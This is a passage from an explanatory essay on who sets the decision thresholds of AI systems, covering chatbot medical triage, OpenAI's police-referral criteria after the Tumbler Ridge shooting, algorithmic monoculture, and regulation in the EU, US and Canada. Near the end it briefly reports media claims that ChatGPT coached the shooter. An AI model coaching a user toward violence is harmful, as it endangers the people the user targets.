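| Grok-3, Grok-4 | 65.0%, 71.8% (+6.8) | 23 of 25, 25 of 26 (+4.2) | 7, 7 of 28 | 15, 9 of 28 |

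The newer version of Claude Sonnet was slightly less accurate than the older one, and it called more than twice as many urgent cases emergencies. It also caught the two emergencies that the older version had missed. Together, these changes suggest a lower threshold for emergency care. The published totals give only the net change, which is nine more urgent cases called emergencies. That increase is statistically significant if no more than four urgent cases moved the other way, from emergency to a lower level. It is one of many comparisons in the table, so it should be tested again.

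Gemini's thresholds moved in the opposite direction, most clearly at the boundary between routine care and an assessment within a week. The newer version overestimated the urgency of 12 fewer routine cases. At most two cases can have moved the other way, so chance probably doesn't explain the change. The two GPT models gave nearly the same results at every level.

The changes in emergency sensitivity are much weaker evidence. They come from two emergencies for Claude, one for Gemini and none for GPT. Grok-3 and Grok-4 each lack answers for several emergencies, and they lack different ones. On the 23 emergencies that both answered, Grok-3 missed two and Grok-4 missed one of the same two, so Grok-4's 4.2-point gain reflects a single patient.

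With 28 emergencies, at least six have to change, all in the same direction, for the exact test to give a significant result, which is a shift of 21 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for a score of 28 out of 28 extends down to 87.7 percent, so even a model with a perfect score could still miss about one emergency in eight. To detect an update that makes the model miss 5 percent of emergencies it used to catch and catch 1 percent it used to miss, an evaluator would need about 292 emergencies.

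The comparison also didn't use identical prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new message for each chatbot and case, so two versions of a model received the same facts in different words. Average accuracy barely depended on who wrote the messages, but the differences in wording could have changed the answer for a few patients.

### When the old version disappears or changes

A paired test needs answers from both versions, and developers may withdraw the old one before anyone runs the comparison. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested Grok-3 and Grok-4 in March 2026, but when they tried to fill in six missing answers in August, neither model was still available through the service they used. GPT-3.5 was also unavailable by the time of the test of 22 ChatGPT models. An operator can prepare by running the full set of cases several times on each version while it is in service and storing every answer.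 The stored answers are enough for a paired test, but the operator can't run new cases on a version after it is withdrawn.

A model can also change without a new name. Some names always lead to the developer's latest version, while others are pinned to a version the provider presents as fixed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 model interfaces for more than four months. Every hour they sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public, and none in the 19 OpenAI interfaces. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

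This check costs about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, but it works only where the provider returns probabilities, as 23 percent of the reachable interfaces on one large gateway did. It can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a change in the reply to "x" doesn't mean that any threshold has moved. It is useful as a signal to run the stored cases again.

Makers of consumer products put hidden instructions before the user's message and may filter the reply. Changing those instructions can alter a threshold even if the model stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues point to three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on X with altered hidden instructions, two blamed on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. Weilnhammer and colleagues accessed their models through a developer interface, so their results may not hold for the corresponding apps.

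Anyone who relies on an app has to test the app itself and record the date. Testing weekly at the 5 percent level will raise two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes. The operator can check an alarm with a second run on fresh cases before acting on it.

### What medical device regulators require

Medical software is one field where the law already covers updates. In the United States, a company generally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a device on the market. The company can also submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release updates that stay within it without a separate review for each one.

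Other countries may adopt similar rules. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised principles for regulators that want to allow such plans, along with the main elements a plan should contain, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

Rules written for generative AI are still at an early stage. In a discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asks for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the proposed framework accounts for how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. This applies only to software that legally counts as a medical device, which many general chatbots may not.

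A change control plan could include a limit on how far a threshold may move. For example, a manufacturer could promise to release an update only if the confidence interval for the net shift towards less urgent advice stays below 3 points. This is stricter than requiring a non-significant McNemar test, which the manufacturer could pass by testing too few cases. If 14 percent of answers change and the changes balance out, the manufacturer needs about 600 cases to reduce the margin of error to 3 points.

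The manufacturer also has to know that the model has changed. If its device sends each case to another company's model, that company can alter the model without changing the device's software. The manufacturer then needs either a contract that fixes the model version or regular tests of its own.

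## Who should set the thresholds

A limit on how far an update may move a threshold protects patients only if the threshold was sensible to begin with, and measurement alone can't establish that. Among the Istanbul children, Grok 3 caught more critical cases than ChatGPT 4o but raised more false alarms. Whether the extra catches justify the extra false alarms depends on how much worse it is to miss a critical case than to raise a false alarm, and accuracy tests can't determine that.

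### Why the choice is a value judgement

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the general argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner wrote that how strong it has to be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". People rightly want better evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. How much evidence is enough is therefore partly an ethical question. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

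Facts can narrow the range of reasonable cost ratios. Doctors can find out how often a blood clot kills when treatment starts two days late, and a hospital can work out what a needless visit costs. But no study can show how many needless nights in a waiting room are as bad as one death. The comparison is even harder when the two errors harm different people. The man with the sore calf bears the risk if he stays at home, but if he goes in and has no clot, the patients behind him in the queue also wait longer.

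Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decision to the people who have to act. The same batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, for example, and no single standard of evidence suits both uses. A language model that followed this advice would report, say, a 10 percent chance of an emergency and let the hospital or the patient apply a cutoff. Most of the value judgement would then be in the cutoff, which people can see and change.

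Some value judgements stay hidden because probabilities depend on judgement calls too. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), examined studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists classified slides of liver tissue, some of them borderline, and counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides. An expert who counts every doubtful slide as a tumour makes dioxin look more dangerous, and that choice affects every probability calculated from the counts.

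Somebody also had to label the cases used to train, rescale or test the probabilities that models report, and decide whether a patient counted as an emergency when physicians disagreed. The probabilities may also change with the stakes, as they did in the small models that changed their estimates when the prompt mentioned costs. A frightened person may want advice more than a number, so a chatbot needs a default threshold even if it also reports the probability.

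### OpenAI's threshold for telling the police

In February 2026, a threshold of this kind became a national political issue in Canada. OpenAI scans ChatGPT conversations for signs of planned violence. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag accounts, and trained staff then review them in context. The most serious cases are investigated further. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI therefore has separate thresholds for flagging an account, banning it and referring it to the police. Software applies the first, and if it fails to flag an account, the reviewers may never see it.

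In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a user in British Columbia who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. OpenAI banned the account. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company later said its threshold for a referral to police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had not identified credible or imminent planning.

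On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed two family members at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police the previous June. The province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

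By then OpenAI had already changed its threshold. Its vice president of global policy explained the change in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). Several months earlier, the company had begun working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to refine its criteria. It had since made them more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account "if it were discovered today". She also disclosed that the shooter had used a second account, which the company found only after the shooter's name became public. Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed and got no answer.

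The date matters because a lower threshold applies to old cases as well as new ones. If the change came before the shooting, the account banned in June already met the new criteria, and reviewing recent bans again could have caught it. O'Leary promised better detection of banned users who return and periodic reviews of the automated systems' thresholds, but did not commit to re-examining accounts banned under the old criteria.

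The published standard barely changed and remained an "imminent and credible" risk, but reviewers' evidence requirements for calling a risk imminent and credible did change. As a result, the same account fell below the threshold in 2025 and would be above it in 2026, and someone who read only the published standard could not have noticed the difference.

The word "credible" leaves the threshold open. Suppose, for illustration, that missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad as sending the police to a harmless user. The threshold for referral is then a probability of 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1 percent, and about 999 of every 1,000 users exactly at that threshold would be harmless. Most people would probably not call a one-in-a-thousand risk "credible". But a company that waited for a 20 percent probability would be treating a missed attack as only four times as bad as a needless referral, which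 few people would defend for a school shooting.

The calculation also assumes that a referral always prevents the attack. If the police could stop only one attack in ten, a referral would do a tenth as much good, and the threshold would rise to about 1 percent. British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in California in September, that "one telephone call to the RCMP", the Canadian federal police, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The shooter already had a history of mental health contacts with police, so officers might have taken a warning more seriously, or they might have learned little from it that would have let them act.

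A single attack proves that OpenAI missed a case, but not where the threshold should have been. To judge that, we would need to know how many similar accounts belonged to people who harmed nobody, and OpenAI has not published that number. The province can't judge the original decision either, because OpenAI has refused to give it the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

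OpenAI has since disclosed that it made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters, users, conversations, arrests or charges. We can't tell from the total whether the threshold fell, because better detection, more users or more threats would also have raised the total.

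One of the cases OpenAI cited as evidence that referrals help also shows how a referral can harm the user. OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's government. He was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, and spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies guilt and argues that investigators received only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child if the plans were real, but if they weren't, C_false includes the 54 days in custody.

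OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't said which figures the report will contain. Counts of flagged, banned and referred accounts would help, along with the share of referrals in which police found a real plan. These figures would reflect changes in users' behaviour as well as changes in the threshold. To separate the two, the company could keep a fixed set of anonymised borderline cases and have reviewers decide them again under each new set of criteria, much as an operator reruns stored cases on a new model version.

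Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. "Fixating" is as open to interpretation as "credible", and a model will apply this new threshold directly.

### Who could decide

If nobody else sets a threshold, the developer in effect sets it, perhaps without meaning to. There is also a case for letting developers set thresholds deliberately, because they can test them before release and can see patterns across far more conversations than any hospital or police force does. OpenAI describes its aim as reducing harm "through sensible defaults", and a default is unavoidable in a product that hundreds of millions of people use for purposes as different as doing homework and asking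 about chest pain.

A developer that sets its own thresholds bears only some of the consequences of its errors. Failing to escalate before a shooting brings lawsuits and hearings, while an unnecessary emergency visit barely affects the developer. Outsiders also find the developer's reasoning hard to check. An article in The Tyee (2026), a Canadian news site, warns that if referrals depend on "opaque corporate criteria", then "the most vulnerable users may stop disclosing", though it adds that nobody has studied this effect. If the effect is real, lowering a threshold would be partly self-defeating, because the people it was meant to catch would disclose less.

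The organisation that uses the model knows things the developer doesn't. A hospital knows how long its queue is, whether a nurse can phone the patient in the morning, and how far its patients have to travel. A needless trip to the emergency department is a much greater burden for someone who lives four hours away than for someone in the same city. The organisation can state in the prompt how seriously it weighs each kind of error, or apply a cutoff outside the model, and it usually has to answer for the result. But it also has a budget, and an insurer that refuses a necessary operation saves money while the patient suffers the harm. Left to itself, such an organisation may weigh the errors in a way that protects its finances and describe this as clinical caution.

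Professional bodies already set some thresholds openly. In 2015 NICE, the public body that writes clinical guidelines for England, published revised advice on suspected cancer, drawn up by a committee of clinicians and lay members. The committee based most of its recommendations for urgent referral of adults on a 3 percent chance of cancer, whereas earlier advice had rarely gone below 5 percent. By the cost-based rule, 5 percent implies that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless referral, and 3 percent implies about 32 times. In trauma care, the American College of Surgeons has long treated about 5 percent under-triage as acceptable, and has accepted 25 to 35 percent over-triage to keep it that low.

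Doctors understand the consequences of each error better than most people, but they aren't necessarily experts on how much patients mind them. In *Preferences for cancer investigation*, Banks and colleagues (2014) described symptoms to 3,469 people in English general practices and gave a risk of cancer between 1 and 10 percent. 88 percent wanted tests in the first case they read. Many patients would evidently choose a lower threshold than NICE did. But the participants weren't paying for the tests or waiting behind others who had them, and a committee has to consider both cost and waiting times.

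Legislators can bind every company at once and can be voted out. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues that the gap between OpenAI's promises and their implementation is "precisely where enforceable legal obligations become necessary". Two days before O'Leary's letter, federal ministers told OpenAI that they would consider new laws if it didn't find better ways to alert the police, according to Osman (2026). The timing suggests that the threat of legislation can change company policy.

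A law can distort a threshold as well as correct it. An article in the *Epoch Times* about Canada's online safety bill argues that unclear duties and large fines would push chatbot companies to monitor and report more of their users. Under the cost-based rule, a fine for missing a dangerous user raises the company's C_miss, while its C_false stays the same if there is no penalty for reporting a harmless one. The threshold then falls below the point legislators would have chosen if they had weighed both errors. A penalty for careless referrals would counteract this. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, raises the more basic question of how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state".

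The people affected by a decision have a claim to set its threshold because the errors fall on them, and there is some evidence that they can set priorities in practice. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food to other organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff compared pairs of possible deliveries. The researchers built a model of each participant's priorities, then used the models' outputs as votes on where each donation should go. Deciding who should take part is harder when a threshold affects strangers. For police referrals, the affected groups include people who write violent fiction, people in distress, and people who don't know they will become victims. In *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, Canada's government lists citizens' assemblies among the consultations behind its online safety bill, but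 those assemblies discussed democratic expression and young people's safety, not how to weigh one kind of error against the other.

Individual users have the strongest claim where they bear most of the harm from either kind of error, as in triage at home. The man with the sore calf might prefer a wasted night to a 10 percent risk, and another patient with the same leg might not, so a chatbot could ask them. Asking works less well for someone who is confused, in severe pain or suicidal, and it ignores the effect on other patients in the queue. Letting users set the threshold makes no sense for a benefit claim or a police referral, since nearly every applicant would choose to be approved and no one planning an attack would choose to be reported.

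In April, OpenAI announced a tool that lets adults name a trusted contact, whom the company would notify if the user may need support. The user picks the contact, but OpenAI decides how much concern justifies a message. OpenAI may also contact parents of teenagers after "possible signs of acute distress", which sounds like a much lower threshold than the one for contacting police. The comparison is loose because the two rules concern different dangers, but a lower threshold makes sense for parents, since an unnecessary message to a parent usually does less damage than an unnecessary visit from the police.

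The competing claims to set the thresholds are easier to reconcile if different parties decide different parts of the question. For medical triage, a professional body that includes patients could publish a cost ratio and the reasons for it. A hospital could depart from that ratio within stated limits, for example because it is far from its patients, and a competent patient could ask for more or less caution. For benefits and police referrals, where the person can't choose and the state is involved, legislators have a better claim to set the ratio than any company. In both cases, the developer would be responsible for building a model that follows the chosen ratio and publishing evidence that it does.

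### One model everywhere, or several

Whoever sets the threshold also has to decide how uniform it should be. American disability examiners differ in generosity, so the decision for 23 percent of applicants depends on which examiner they get. Using a single model would remove that variation, but any mistake in its threshold would apply to everyone.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that the wrong in arbitrary decisions lies mainly in repeatedly excluding the same people, rather than in the arbitrariness of any one decision. People rejected by one employer for an arbitrary reason can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same software, they are shut out of a whole line of work.

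Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 30 percent of a group of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, about 2.7 percent of the applicants (0.3³) are refused by all three. If the lenders all use one model that gives consistent answers, they all refuse the same 30 percent. The total number of refusals is the same in both cases, but with the shared model, everyone who is refused once can't get a loan from any of the three.

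A shared model can also lead to worse decisions overall, even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan prove this for two firms that take turns hiring from the same applicants. If both use the same ranking, the second firm repeats the first one's mistakes, whereas an independent ranking would add new information. Each firm may still do better by adopting the more accurate tool, whatever the other does, so both may adopt it even though they would hire better people if neither did.

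Variety has drawbacks too. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg show that more applicants get their first choice under a shared ranking. A shared ranking also gives less of an advantage to people who send many applications. When employers judge independently, each extra application is another chance that somebody will overrate the applicant, and people with more time and money can send more applications.

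Tests of real systems suggest that using several models produces less variety than one might expect. Toups and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied commercial systems for images, speech and text. The systems all failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and when one system improved, it rarely fixed the cases that all the others also got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, covers more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

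The psychiatric cases show the same clustering in triage. Seven of the 15 chatbots missed the emergency of the person with severe panic disorder. If this person had asked one of those seven and then another of the 15 at random, the chance of a second miss would have been 6 in 14, or 43 percent. Across all emergencies, the chatbots missed only 5.5 percent. Yet the same chatbots differed greatly in where they switched from one triage level to the next. A patient with an ordinary borderline problem could therefore get different advice depending on which chatbot they asked, while many of the chatbots could give the same wrong advice about an unusual emergency.

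The value of having varied thresholds depends on whether applicants can go elsewhere. Someone refused by one lender can try another, but someone who needs a disability benefit has only one agency to apply to. If that agency assigned cases at random to several models, the outcome would depend on which model handled the case, just as it can depend on which examiner does, and applicants would get no second chance. One published threshold with a real right of appeal to a person would serve them better, because a lawyer or journalist can challenge a single rule more easily than many inconsistent decisions.

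However, organisations can apply the same threshold without using the same model. When Lin had each rater of depression interviews select the same number of people, two raters still disagreed about roughly a fifth of participants. A regulator could therefore fix the cost ratio and let organisations use different models to estimate the probabilities. An agency could also have a second model, or a person, reread every refusal near the threshold. This extra chance would in effect lower the threshold, so the agency would have to adjust for it. For example, if two models each independently approve half of the applicants with a given level of need, and one approval is enough, 75 percent of those applicants get the benefit.

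Where places are scarce, another option is to allocate some of them at random, as Shomik Jain and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. With 50 supported homes and 400 applicants, the difference in score between the 50th and 51st applicants may be mostly noise. A lottery among applicants near the cutoff would at least keep the same people from losing every time to the same error. If the model ranks people badly, a lottery would be a poor remedy, because it would spread the harm without fixing the ranking.

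### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers many of the decisions in which implicit thresholds matter. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they triage emergency patients, help public authorities decide who gets essential benefits, or assess creditworthiness. The classification depends mainly on the purpose the provider states, so a general chatbot that people ask about chest pain may not count as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

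Once the Act's duties apply, providers will have to state how accurate their systems are. That reveals little about a threshold, since systems with very different thresholds can be equally accurate. Providers must also keep a technical file for the authorities describing the main classification choices and what the system is designed to optimise. This comes closer to disclosing the threshold, but the public has no general right to see the file. Public bodies must assess the risks to fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. A benefits agency could state its cost ratio in that assessment, although the Act doesn't require it to.

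Under European data protection law, a company cannot always avoid responsibility for a decision by reporting only a probability. SCHUFA, a German agency, gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing this score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Jeffrey's division of labour between the expert who estimates and the person who decides therefore holds in law only if the lender really makes the decision.

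In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The software must serve health professionals and let them independently review the basis of its recommendations, so advice given directly to patients doesn't qualify. Under guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules merely because software offers a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Borderline cases, where the software's threshold decides the outcome, have two defensible answers by definition, so software that gives such a patient a single level of urgency would seem to fall outside this policy.

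The regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough, but lenders don't have to disclose what that score was. An applicant may learn that their debts were too high without learning how much lower they needed to be.

Canada is considering a duty that mentions thresholds more directly, in Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced in June 2026. Voice Online's *New act will prevent children under the age of 16* says the bill would require chatbot services to be "transparent in terms of their reporting thresholds in crisis situations", while the government's summary describes the corresponding duty as putting emergency measures in place. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*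 (2026) says the bill would require companies to publish their policies and statistics, not to report incidents. On that reading, a company could keep a high threshold for calling the police as long as it disclosed it, which would weaken the objection that fines would push companies to report more people.

The bill would also require a chatbot service to interrupt the conversation immediately when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and then direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. Companies that break the rules could face penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater. Someone has to decide when a user has "expressed an intention". A teenager who writes "I could kill my brother" probably hasn't, though adding a time and a place would probably change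 that. For messages between these two cases, the model would apply its own threshold unless the regulations supply one.

The bill was at second reading in August (Parliament of Canada, *Safe Social Media Act*), and DLA Piper says its provisions could take years to come into force. British Columbia wanted more from the start (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026), and in September it also asked for a Criminal Code change to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Days later, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. It was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT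 reports*, 2026).

The value of a disclosure duty will depend on what companies have to disclose. OpenAI could comply with a weak version by publishing the words "imminent and credible risk", which stayed the same while the company's threshold changed. A stronger version would require a company to disclose its decisions on a set of invented borderline conversations, and to update the set whenever its criteria change. Publishing the full set could show a person planning violence what to leave out, so the regulator could keep it confidential and publish only a few examples, along with the number of decisions that changed in each direction.
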